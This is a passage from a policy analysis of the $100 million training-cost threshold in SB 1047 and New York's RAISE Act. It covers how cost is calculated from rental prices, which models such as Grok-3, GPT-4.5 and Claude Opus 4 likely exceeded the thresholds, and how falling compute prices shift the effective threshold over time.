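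Even this criticism came with the concession that the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million, so a developer that stayed just below the line would be training something less capable than models already on the market. Such a developer could have used the limited duty exemption anyway, so the cost floor only saved it some paperwork. That was reasonable in early June, but it stopped being true when the committee abolished the exemption two weeks later. From then on, a developer below the floor avoided the safety protocol, the tests and the audits.

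Others replied that the damage was mild. If spending more money reliably produces more capable models, the first dangerous one should be very expensive, and the bill still covered the handful of companies that could afford it. By the time a company could train a dangerous model for $100 million, governments would have had years of experience with more expensive ones. They acknowledged that this argument fails if a dangerous model arrives very soon, or if a sudden improvement in algorithms makes one cheap before anyone has prepared.

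The reply is persuasive about the first dangerous model but weaker about later ones. Once a capability exists, other developers usually reproduce it for less, eventually for under $100 million. The argument then depends on governments using the time they have gained. Under SB 1047, the legislature would have had to change the $100 million floor itself, because the body assigned to update the thresholds had no authority over that figure.

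Andreessen Horowitz, an opponent of the bill, raised the same issue in an interview on its website, asking one of its partners, Anjney Midha, whether attaching a dollar amount made the compute threshold obsolete. The dollar amount does make it obsolete once computing costs less than $1 per 10^18 operations. Clark's two estimates fall on either side of that price, so in 2024 whether the compute threshold still mattered could depend on which chips a developer rented.

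### Startups and open models

Small companies continued to oppose the bill despite the dollar figure. More than 140 of them signed a letter from Y Combinator, a startup investor, warning that the bill could "inadvertently threaten the vibrancy" of California's technology industry, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The International Center for Law & Economics (2024) published a coalition letter in June that objected to the paired test. The signatories predicted that it would create confusion, set the regulator and developers against each other and interfere with competition. This could happen if two rivals trained models of the same size a year apart and only the first, which paid higher prices, had to comply.

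Andreessen Horowitz went further in its letter, calling the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless". It said that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above that amount, and that several companies in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the bill counted only the computing used to train one model, and a company that raises $100 million also has to pay staff, run experiments and serve customers. Some startups did have enough money to cross the threshold, but Andreessen Horowitz didn't really address the policy question of whether a company that can spend $100 million on a single training run still needs protection as a startup.

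The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. This was wrong even for the June text. The duties applied to developers, meaning only companies that trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with enough compute to pass the threshold. A startup that adapted someone else's model with a little extra training would not have had to write a safety protocol.

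The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the bill discouraged companies from training their own large models because it required so little of those that built on existing ones. The group expected fewer new competitors at the top of the market as a result. A cost floor only partly addresses this concern, because newcomers are exempt while their models are small but take on the duties when they try to catch up with the largest companies.

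Concerns about open models were harder to address with a dollar threshold. Meta's Llama models were the best-known example, and the company had counted 20 million downloads of Llama 3 within a few months. A small company that fine-tuned such a model was below the floor, but the model's publisher, if the model was large enough to be covered, had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm. The drafters had conceded that the shutdown requirement would apply only to copies the developer controlled, but they kept this wider duty of care. If that duty made publishers more cautious, small companies would have fewer models to build on, even though the bill placed no direct requirements on them.

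Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which develop or host open-source software and models, wrote to Wiener on August 8 that the bill still needed substantial changes to avoid harming the open-source community. Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the editorial board of the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the company agreed with Wiener's goals but remained concerned about "open source innovation". He said the bill was "really hard" to fix by editing its text. Each amendment had made the cost figures more generous to small companies, but these objections were about how the bill treated models above the cost threshold.

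### The veto

The Assembly passed the final text on August 28, 2024, and the Senate on August 29. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He wrote in his veto message that the key question in the debate was whether to base the threshold on "the cost and number of computations needed to develop an AI model" or to evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of both.

Newsom preferred regulation based on actual risks. "By focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models," he wrote, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, so a large model faced strict standards even for basic functions while a smaller one making sensitive decisions faced none.

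The Chamber of Commerce had raised a similar objection in April, before the bill had a cost test. The objection applies equally to thresholds set in operations and in dollars, so a different dollar amount would not have answered it. The agency's yearly review would not have answered it either, because the agency could change the compute threshold for all models but could not designate a single worrying model below it. The European Commission can do this under the AI Act.

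The $100 million floor made the bill more vulnerable to Newsom's objection that it covered too little. Wiener had added the floor to answer people who thought the bill covered too much. The same amendment removed a performance test that covered any model matching the benchmark results of a much larger one. That test would have reached some of the smaller models Newsom had in mind, but probably not the specialized ones. A model built only to design proteins, for example, would do badly on benchmarks of general ability even if it were dangerous.

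## How the bills told developers to calculate training cost

SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act both based training cost on what the computing would have cost to rent, not on what the developer paid. The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed in August 2024 required developers to price their training compute at "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", using their own reasonable assessment.

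New York's definition, ten months later, is nearly identical, with three additions. In the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as both houses passed it that June, "compute cost" covers only the "final training run", and the market prices must be "published" and must be US prices.

| Question | SB 1047 (August 2024) | RAISE Act (June 2025) | What the wording leaves open |
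|---|---|---|---|
| Whose price? | Average market price of cloud compute | Average published US price of cloud compute | List or contract price, which chips, how to average |
| On what date? | Start of training | Start of training | Training that comes in stages |
| For which work? | The compute that trained the model | The final training run | Post-training, restarts, generated data |
| Who decides? | The developer, reasonably | The person doing the training, reasonably | What counts as reasonable |

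### One run at several prices

Suppose a developer trains a model with just over 10^26 operations on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40 percent utilisation. Each chip performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600, or 1.44 × 10^18, operations in an hour, so the run takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million and both bills cover the model. At $1.40, it costs about $97 million and neither bill does. The cost reaches the $100 million threshold at about $1.44 per chip-hour, which is equivalent to one dollar per 10^18 operations.

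These assumptions roughly fit Nvidia's H100. The costs that Denain and Wu calculated for the H800, a version of the same chip for the Chinese market, imply a peak speed of almost exactly 10^15 operations per second. Utilisation of 40 percent is the middle of Epoch AI's range for large runs, although Denain and Wu assumed only 15 to 35 percent. Utilisation affects the cost of a run as much as the rental price. At 30 percent the break-even price falls to $1.08, and at 50 percent it rises to $1.80. If chips rent for $1.70 an hour, a developer that achieves 40 percent spends $118 million on a run, while a rival that achieves 50 percent can train the same model for $94 million and is not covered by the law.

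Rental prices for the H100 vary far more than that. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports one-year contract prices from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) collects list prices. Applied to the 69 million chip-hours, their figures give these costs:

| H100 price | Per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest listing, July 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | $1.38 | $96 million |
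| One-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $118 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $163 million |
| Google's list price, July 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | $11.06 | $768 million |
| Most expensive listing, July 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | $12.29 | $853 million |

Only the cheapest listing puts the cost of the run below $100 million, and that price would be hard to defend as an average. It also comes from the part of the market least able to supply a large training run. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or similar chips in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. An H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and for close to $3 by August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian-language report on figures from the data company Silicon Data. At $3, the run costs $208 million.

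In 2024 the result was less certain. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median posted price of $1.35 in October 2024, the month after the veto, for a group of chips that includes the H100. At that price the run costs $94 million. The group also includes slower, cheaper chips, so $1.35 is probably too low for an H100, but SB 1047 didn't require developers to exclude those chips from the average.

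The choice of price affects whether a run is covered only when the run uses fairly close to 10^26 operations. For a run of 10^27 operations on the same chips, the break-even price is 14 cents, about a tenth of the cheapest listed price.

### What "average market price" could mean

"Cloud compute" covers many products at very different prices. In Sarı's latest figures, the median posted price is $5.45 an hour for the newest chips and $1.60 for the group that includes the H100. Prices also change at different rates. H200 rental prices rose 160 percent between January and the fall of 2026, while H100 prices rose 35 percent, according to data cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A price per chip-hour means little without the chip's speed, so the sensible reading is that a developer should use the average price for the chip it trained on. Neither bill says this, and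 a developer could try to argue for an average price per operation across the whole market.

Any real price index also has to choose how to average. If nine small cloud companies rent out a chip at $1.40 an hour and one large company charges $11, the average is $2.36 when each seller counts equally. If the large company does half the business and the average is weighted by share of business, it is $6.20. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted mean that combines prices from large clouds, smaller clouds and online marketplaces with surveys of contract prices.

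New York seems to have included the word "published" so that outsiders could look up the price. But published prices mostly come from a different part of the market from the one where AI developers rent chips. According to SemiAnalysis, most rentals run for at least six months at privately negotiated prices that don't appear in public databases, and list prices often change only after contract prices have moved. AI developers dominate the market for four- and five-year deals, which can involve tens of thousands of chips each. SB 1047 left out "published", so a developer could rely on contract prices, which are closer to what companies like it pay but much harder for anyone else to check.

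Better public prices have started to appear. SemiAnalysis, which had tracked contract prices for its clients since 2023, opened its one-year H100 index to the public in 2026. S&P Global Energy has announced daily US rental prices for four Nvidia chips. This is close to what the New York wording seems to have assumed, although the prices cover on-demand and interruptible rentals, not long contracts. CME Group, a derivatives exchange, planned to launch futures contracts on H100 and B200 rental prices in October 2026, but they failed to get regulatory approval in time, according to Campbell in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. In the CME Group (2026) announcement, the chief executive of Silicon Data, whose indexes the contracts would follow, said that two companies buying the same capacity "could pay wildly different prices" with no way of knowing who had the better deal.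 She was promoting a product, but her description matches the spread in list prices.

New York no longer needs any of these prices to identify large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the state has replaced its compute-based definition with one based on revenue.

### Why the start of training

The run in the example would use 30,000 chips for about 96 days, and prices can change a lot in that time. Tunguz, an investor who follows one of the rental indexes, recorded the price of Nvidia's B200 chip rising from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. A run that needed 40 million B200-hours would have cost $92 million under either definition if it began in early March, but $198 million if it began in mid-April.

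Both bills use the price on the first day of training, which avoids arguments about price changes during a run. SB 1047 didn't do this at first. thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* reproduces the June 2024 wording, which referred to prices as the developer assessed them "at the time of training". That could have meant the first day, the last day or an average over the run. The later wording suits a law whose duties begin before training, because a developer can multiply the current price by its planned chip-hours to find out whether it has to comply.

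The New York State Assembly's first draft of the RAISE Act, from March 2025, required a company to publish a safety protocol before it began the training run that would make it a large developer, so calculating the cost with prices from the start of training made sense. The version passed in June dropped this requirement but kept the pricing date, which was less necessary because the Act's duties now began only before a model's deployment.

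The starting price doesn't determine how many chip-hours the run will take. A run planned at $95 million that needs 10 percent more computing than expected will cost $104.5 million. Under SB 1047, the developer should then have had its safety protocol and shutdown capability in place months earlier. SB 1047 had no equivalent of the European Commission's rule that providers keep monitoring their compute.

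The bills also don't specify which price applies when training happens in stages. A developer might finish pre-training in the spring and begin a long period of reinforcement learning in the fall, after rental prices have doubled. The phrase "the start of training" suggests that the spring price applies to both stages, but someone could argue just as plausibly that the fall work was a separate run with its own starting price.

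### Which work counts

Both definitions count only compute, so they exclude salaries and purchased data. This matters because a developer can often choose between paying people for data and having a model generate it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that human-written data costs more than machine-generated data but uses no compute, while generating data with a model uses a great deal. A developer that pays experts $50 million to write model answers adds nothing to its compute cost. If it generates the answers with another model, the compute might count as part of training, but neither bill settles this.

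Failed attempts are a larger expense. SB 1047 counted the cost of the computing power used to train the covered model, which on the most natural reading excludes an earlier run that the developer abandoned. The March draft of the RAISE Act was similarly loose, referring to compute used "in training a model". A later version made the exclusion explicit by adding the words "final training run". Compute for the whole project in the $139 million example would cost between $167 million and $556 million, based on Cottier and colleagues' multiple of 1.2 to 4. A developer could spend $300 million on compute for a model and stay below the threshold if its final run cost $90 million.

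"Final" is unclear when training has several stages. A developer that pre-trains a model for three months and then does a month of reinforcement learning could claim that the last month was the final run. The drafters probably meant the run that produced the released model, as opposed to trial runs. I expect a court would read it that way, though the text isn't explicit.

The compute half of the New York test doesn't contain these words, so on a literal reading, a developer would count every operation that trained the model toward the 10^26 threshold, but only the cost of the final run toward the $100 million threshold.

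The RAISE Act used the same definition of cost in its rule for distilled models, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. Because only the final run counted, that figure excluded the cost of training the larger model and probably also the cost of generating the larger model's answers. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses to produce the finished system, partly because a narrow definition encourages developers to move work outside it.

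### Who does the calculation

The developer calculates the training cost, and at first nobody else has to see the calculation. SB 1047 named no official source for compute prices, and a developer that concluded its cost was below $100 million had nothing to file. The word "reasonably" gave the attorney general grounds to challenge a developer's calculation in court. A company that priced a 30,000-chip run at the cheapest listing on a marketplace would have had trouble defending that choice. It could have defended using a one-year contract price instead of a list price much more easily, even if that put its model just under the threshold.

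Cloud companies would have had to make a similar judgment under SB 1047, which required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model and to assess whether the customer intended to do so. An operator knows its prices and how many chips a customer has rented, but it may not know the customer's utilisation or whether the customer is also renting chips elsewhere.

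New York's March draft would have required large developers to send the attorney general an updated total of their compute costs with each annual audit report. This rule applied only to companies that had already concluded they were above the threshold, so it would not have identified a company that had wrongly concluded it was below. The June version removed both the audit and the cost report.

*RTFB*, thezvi's essay on the June text, called the text's definition of cost "as clear and generous as one could hope". The definition was generous because it counted only the final run and let the developer choose a reasonable price. It was clear enough for a developer whose run cost $500 million, but much less clear for one whose run cost close to $100 million.

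### Renters and owners

A market-price rule treats companies that rent chips and companies that own them alike. Suppose two developers each carry out the run in the example when the average rental price is $2. Under SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, both runs cost $139 million. The first developer rents its chips at the average price and pays that amount. The second owns its chips, and hardware wear and electricity cost it about $70 million, half the rental value, which is roughly the average ratio Cottier and colleagues found. A law based on actual spending would cover the renter and exempt the owner, which is likely to be the larger company.

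Casper and colleagues compare this kind of estimate to "fair value" in financial accounting, where a company values an asset at what the market would pay for it, regardless of its original cost. The rule also removes two of the easier ways to get under a dollar threshold. A private discount doesn't change the average market price, and under the New York wording, neither does moving the run to a country with cheaper computing. A developer can still get under the threshold by switching to cheaper hardware if it calculates the cost from the market price of the chips it trained on.

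Market value is harder to establish than a company's actual spending. Invoices and audited accounts record spending, but somebody has to reconstruct market value from usage records and old prices. Market value can also be a poor measure of what a company can afford. That matters because SB 1047's dollar test was designed to exclude models developed by small companies, according to Inside Global Tech. A startup that had to pay $3 an hour when the average was $1.40 would have spent $208 million on the example run and remained exempt. A company with an old contract at $1.30 would have spent $90 million and been subject to the law if the average had since risen to $2.

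The rule works least well for chips that nobody rents out, such as those a company designs for its own data centers, because they have no market price. The developer could use the rental price of a similar chip and adjust for speed, so that a chip half as fast as an H100 would count at half the price. But peak speed on a data sheet is only a rough guide to how much training a chip can do in an hour, and the choice of comparison chip could determine whether a training cost near the threshold exceeds it.

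### Fines based on training cost

SB 1047 also used the cost of compute to limit fines. If a developer's violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model. For later violations, the limit rose to 30 percent. These limits would have been $13.9 million and $41.7 million for the $139 million run, and $100 million and $300 million for a $1 billion run.

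The penalty clause calculated cost slightly differently from the definition of a covered model. It used average market prices "at the time of training", a looser phrase that the drafters had replaced in the definition, and it didn't mention the developer's own assessment. A court could therefore have arrived at a different cost for the same model. If prices rose from $1.70 to $2.30 during the run, the model would have cost $118 million under the definition and perhaps $139 million, at the average of the two prices, under the penalty clause.

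The clause was also unclear about companies that fine-tuned someone else's model. If a company used $12 million worth of compute to fine-tune a model that had cost $139 million to train, 10 percent could mean $1.2 million or more than $13.9 million, depending on whether the original training counted.

New York's March draft also used percentages. It capped fines at 5 percent of the total compute cost of all the developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. The developer reported that total itself, so reporting a lower one would have lowered its maximum fine. The June version replaced the percentages with fixed caps of $10 million and $30 million. SB 1047's percentages give the same amounts for a model that cost $100 million, the lowest cost at which a newly trained model could be covered.

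For a developer whose frontier models had cost $1 billion in total, the change reduced the maximum fine for a first violation from $50 million to $10 million. For one whose models had cost $120 million, it raised the maximum from $6 million to $10 million. With fixed limits, the attorney general did not have to prove in court what a training run had cost, but the largest developers faced the same maximum fine as a company that had just crossed the threshold.

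## Which models have cost more than $100 million to train

No AI model released before Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 has a published estimate above both of the bill's thresholds. Several may have cost more than $100 million to train, but the largest used only about half of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Two 2025 models from Elon Musk's company xAI are clearly over both thresholds. Outsiders have very little information about the training of most other leading models released since the veto.

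### Models from 2023 and 2024

Cost estimates from Stanford's 2024 AI Index were available when California debated the bill. Campus Technology's *Industry Leading Academia in AI Research* (2024) reported two of them that April: $78 million worth of compute for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both are rental values, as the bill required. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations and Gemini Ultra 5 × 10^25. By these estimates, GPT-4 met neither the cost threshold nor the compute threshold, and Gemini Ultra met only the cost threshold.

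Other figures for GPT-4's cost count different things. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of the final run to the hardware's owner at $40 million, the hardware cost of the model's whole development at $90 million, and the price of buying the hardware outright at $800 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, indicated that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025). He may have been counting staff or experiments. If he meant only the rental value of the final run, GPT-4 did pass the cost half of the threshold.

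The estimates aren't precise enough to rule out that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Cottier and colleagues consider their chip-hour figures accurate to within a factor of three, and an error that large could put GPT-4's cost as low as $26 million or as high as $234 million. They could check their methods against only two models with independently known costs. Training Meta's OPT-175B took 793.5 hours at a reported $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, and the rental method gave $1.5 million. For BLOOM, an open research model, the rental method gave $2 million, while the project's grant and energy records suggest about $1.2 million. Those errors are tolerable, but both runs cost about a fiftieth of the $100 million legal threshold or less.

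The 2025 edition of the Stanford index added two models above $100 million, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at $170 million and xAI's Grok-2 at $107 million. Epoch AI estimates that they took 3.8 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations to train, so neither meets the compute part of the threshold.

It is doubtful that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok-2 meet even the cost requirement. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on H100 chips. At 40 percent utilisation, the run would take about 26 million chip-hours, so a cost of $170 million implies a price of about $6.40 per chip-hour. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost $53 million. The estimate for Grok-2 implies about $5.10 per chip-hour, if xAI also used H100s.

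At the prices behind the Stanford estimates, the $100 million threshold did not change which models the paired test covered. All four models fell below the test's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. They cost between $3.57 and $4.47 per 10^18 operations, so a run large enough to reach the compute threshold would have cost at least $357 million.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, was further from the cost threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it cost "a few $10M's to train" and that its training didn't involve a larger or more expensive model. It was one of the leading models of its year, but it would have met neither half of the test.

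### Grok-3 and later models

Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations. Its estimate is 4.6 × 10^26, which it rates as high-precision. At 40 percent utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, a run of that size costs about $640 million.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, based on 246 million H100-hours at $1.99 an hour. Combined with Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10^26 operations, those hours imply that the chips ran at about 57 percent of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, which is higher than usual for large runs. Training with 8-bit numbers might explain this, or one of the estimates may be off. At 40 percent utilisation the cost would be closer to $700 million, but Grok 4 is far above both thresholds either way.

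Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, also from February 2025, in two ways, which leave it unclear whether the model passed the compute half of the threshold, 10^26 operations. The first estimate, inferred from benchmark scores, is 6.4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. For the second, Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona, that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even the low ends of those ranges give 86 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilisation, though slightly less than 10^26 at 30 percent.

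GPT-4.5 is a clearer case, because even Epoch AI's lowest assumptions put its training cost above $100 million. The low ends of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the price per chip-hour ($1.50 to $3) give $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. Mid-range values, such as 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour, give about $370 million. Epoch AI says it has better evidence about the chips and the length of the run than about the number of operations. Outsiders can therefore apply the dollar threshold to GPT-4.5 more confidently than the compute threshold, although operations are normally easier to measure than cost.

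Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another model from February 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which is below the $100 million threshold. For Claude Opus 4, a larger model released that May, Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and its reasoning allows for anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. At $2 an hour per chip and 40 percent utilisation, training would have cost $69 million to $278 million, so Opus 4 could have met both the compute and cost thresholds or neither.

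In the table, an asterisk marks costs calculated from the number of training operations, assuming $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilisation. The other costs come from published estimates, the inputs to those estimates, or developers' statements.

| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Estimated rental value | Over 10^26? | Over $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $78 million | No | Probably not |
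| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | $191 million | No | Probably; this half only |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Tens of millions | No | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $53 million* to $170 million | No | Depends on price; this half only |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3 × 10^25 | $42 million* to $107 million | No | Depends on price; this half only |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | $640 million* | Yes | Yes |
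| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 | Tens of millions | Probably not | No |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, or more than 10^26 | $130 million to $1.2 billion | Unclear | Almost certainly |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Probably above 10^25 | No estimate | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | $69 million* to $278 million* | Unclear | Unclear |
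| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | $490 million | Yes | Yes |
| Most closed models | 2026 | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Unknown | Unknown |

None of these models clearly used more than 10^26 operations without costing more than $100 million to train. Opus 4 might have, if it used only slightly more than 10^26 operations and Anthropic paid well under $2 an hour for efficient chips.

### What has happened since 2025

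In 2025, supporters of California's SB 53 wrote that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained models with more than 10^26 operations. They put the cost of a run of that size in the high tens of millions of dollars, citing Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for mid-2024, and argued that no early-stage startup could afford it.

The claim about xAI is better supported than the claim about OpenAI, since one of Epoch AI's two methods puts the cost of GPT-4.5 below $100 million. xAI has used well over 10^26 operations, so its models exceed the dollar threshold at any plausible price. The supporters' price for 10^26 operations was somewhat low but not unreasonable, since Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 work out at $98 million for that amount. At the supporters' price, a run of exactly 10^26 operations would have been exempt under SB 1047 because it cost less than $100 million.

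The public list has barely grown since. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs had grown at that rate after Grok 4, they would have passed 3 × 10^27 operations by September 2026. Either growth has slowed or developers have stopped disclosing their largest runs.

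Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using a great deal of compute on experiments before committing to a long pre-training run, and refers to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 as smaller than Grok 4. Disclosure has also worsened. The 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's index had a section on training costs, but the research chapter of the 2026 edition has none.

Developers' remarks suggest that the published estimates miss some expensive runs. In July 2024 Amodei said, without naming the models, that runs costing around $1 billion were already under way. That is about twice Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 a year later. Poleg's chart of the most expensive run can't show whether any are missing, because it rises only when somebody has enough information to estimate the cost of a more expensive run.

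### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the number of training operations. Epoch AI tested its benchmark-score method on models with known compute and found that it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually used 7.9 × 10^24. An error of a factor of 2.2 in either direction would put GPT-4.5 between 2.9 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, and gives no operation count for either.

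For some models, Epoch AI estimated training compute from cost. It inferred the number of operations for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic's remark about its cost, and the number for Mistral Large from a known training cost and a French cloud company's prices. These figures therefore aren't independent evidence that a model's compute and cost agree.

The price of chips causes even larger differences. For older models, Cottier and colleagues used the listed price of each model's likely cloud provider from around the time the developer would have obtained the chips. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used a general market price of about $2. That difference in method is enough to move Llama 3.1-405B across the $100 million threshold. Utilisation matters less for the largest models. Grok-3 would cost about $850 million at 30 percent utilisation and $510 million at 50 percent, so the test covers it at either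 rate.

Whether an estimate includes reinforcement learning also matters, because utilisation is low during that stage. People outside the companies know little about how low it is, and Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent in the body of their article but 1 to 10 percent in its appendix. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilisation, paying $1.40 per chip-hour, for a total of $97 million. Another 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilisation would cost a further $39 million. This stage adds 10 percent to the operations and 40 percent to the cost, and the model passes the paired test only if the estimate includes it.

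Counting all development compute, as Casper and colleagues recommend, would raise nearly every figure in the table.

### How many developers the test would reach

Public estimates for named models put only xAI clearly over both thresholds. OpenAI is very probably over both too, because GPT-4.5 almost certainly cost more than $100 million to train, and the company has had more than a year and a half since releasing it to train a larger model.

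Anthropic and Google probably qualify, but this is unproven. The evidence for Anthropic is one speculative estimate for Opus 4 and Amodei's remark about billion-dollar runs. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro took 1.6 × 10^25 operations, and it gives no count for any later Google model. It lists Gemini 2.5 Pro only as probably above 10^25, based on the model's performance and Google's supply of chips. However, a single Google run in 2023 used computing worth well over $100 million at rental prices, and it would be surprising if the company had not passed 10^26 operations since.

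Meta is a weaker candidate. Its largest model with a published estimate is Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training in mid-2025 and had a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 operations. At $2 per GPU-hour, that run would cost about $72 million. A reasonable count for the United States is therefore four or five developers, though public estimates firmly establish only one. No open-weight model released by mid-2025 has an estimate above 10^26 operations.

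No published estimate puts a Chinese developer's model above both thresholds either. The largest Chinese models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list are Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and ByteDance's Doubao-pro, at 2.5 × 10^25. The Doubao-pro figure is more reliable because Epoch AI calculated it from the model's size and training data. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million on its V3 model, but that figure excludes the cost of much of the work behind the model.

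The evidence is good enough to say that two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had not trained a model costing more than $100 million. Denain and Wu used stock-market filings to show that MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year and Z.ai spent $216 million. They estimated how much of that spending went to final training runs, which came to about $32 million for all of MiniMax's released models together and about $27 million for all of Z.ai's. The Z.ai figure omits hardware the company owns, but the filings suggest that it rented most of what it used for training.

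MiniMax would probably also have escaped the RAISE Act's $5 million rule for distilled models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. This extraction might have made a MiniMax model a regulated "frontier model", but the company's total training cost was still far below the $100 million threshold for a large developer.

These filings cover spending only up to the fall of 2025 and don't cover China's largest technology companies. The training compute of the ten largest Chinese language models has grown about threefold a year since late 2021, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, a developer that trained a model the size of Doubao-pro in late 2024 would reach 10^26 operations in early 2026. Even at the low end of Denain and Wu's assumptions, that training run would cost about $120 million. ByteDance could therefore be over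 both thresholds by now without anyone outside the company being able to show it.

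## What falling compute prices and inflation do to a fixed dollar figure

The price of computing changes from year to year, so a $100 million threshold does not always cover training runs of the same size. General inflation makes $100 million worth less, which tends to bring smaller runs under the law. Better chips let $100 million buy more operations, which exempts larger and more capable models. Leading companies also spend more on each new model, which keeps them above the threshold even as $100 million buys more computing.

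### The threshold in operations

Price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, turns the dollar half of SB 1047's paired test into a number of operations. Since a run has to pass both tests, it has to exceed whichever number is larger:

effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 and (dollar threshold × operations per dollar)

Once a dollar buys more than 10^18 operations, $100 million buys more than 10^26, so the dollar figure sets the effective threshold. If a dollar buys 2 × 10^18 operations, that threshold is 2 × 10^26, and a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations is exempt because it costs $75 million.

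Suppose a dollar buys 10^18 operations at the start and price-performance doubles every two years. The table shows the effective threshold with a fixed $100 million and with a figure that rises 3 percent a year. For comparison, the last column starts with a run the size of Gemini Ultra's, about 5 × 10^25 operations, and grows fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler give for the largest runs.

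| Years elapsed | Price of 10^18 operations | Effective threshold, fixed $100 million | Effective threshold, 3% indexing | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 1 | $0.71 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 2 | $0.50 | 2 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 |
| 3 | $0.35 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^27 |
| 4 | $0.25 | 4 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^28 |

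After four years, the amount of compute needed to reach the threshold has quadrupled without any change in the law, but the compute used in the largest run has grown 256-fold. The largest run passes the threshold in the first year, and by the fourth it costs $3.2 billion, 32 times the threshold. The leading companies stay covered by a wide margin, while companies some way behind them can train increasingly large models without being covered.

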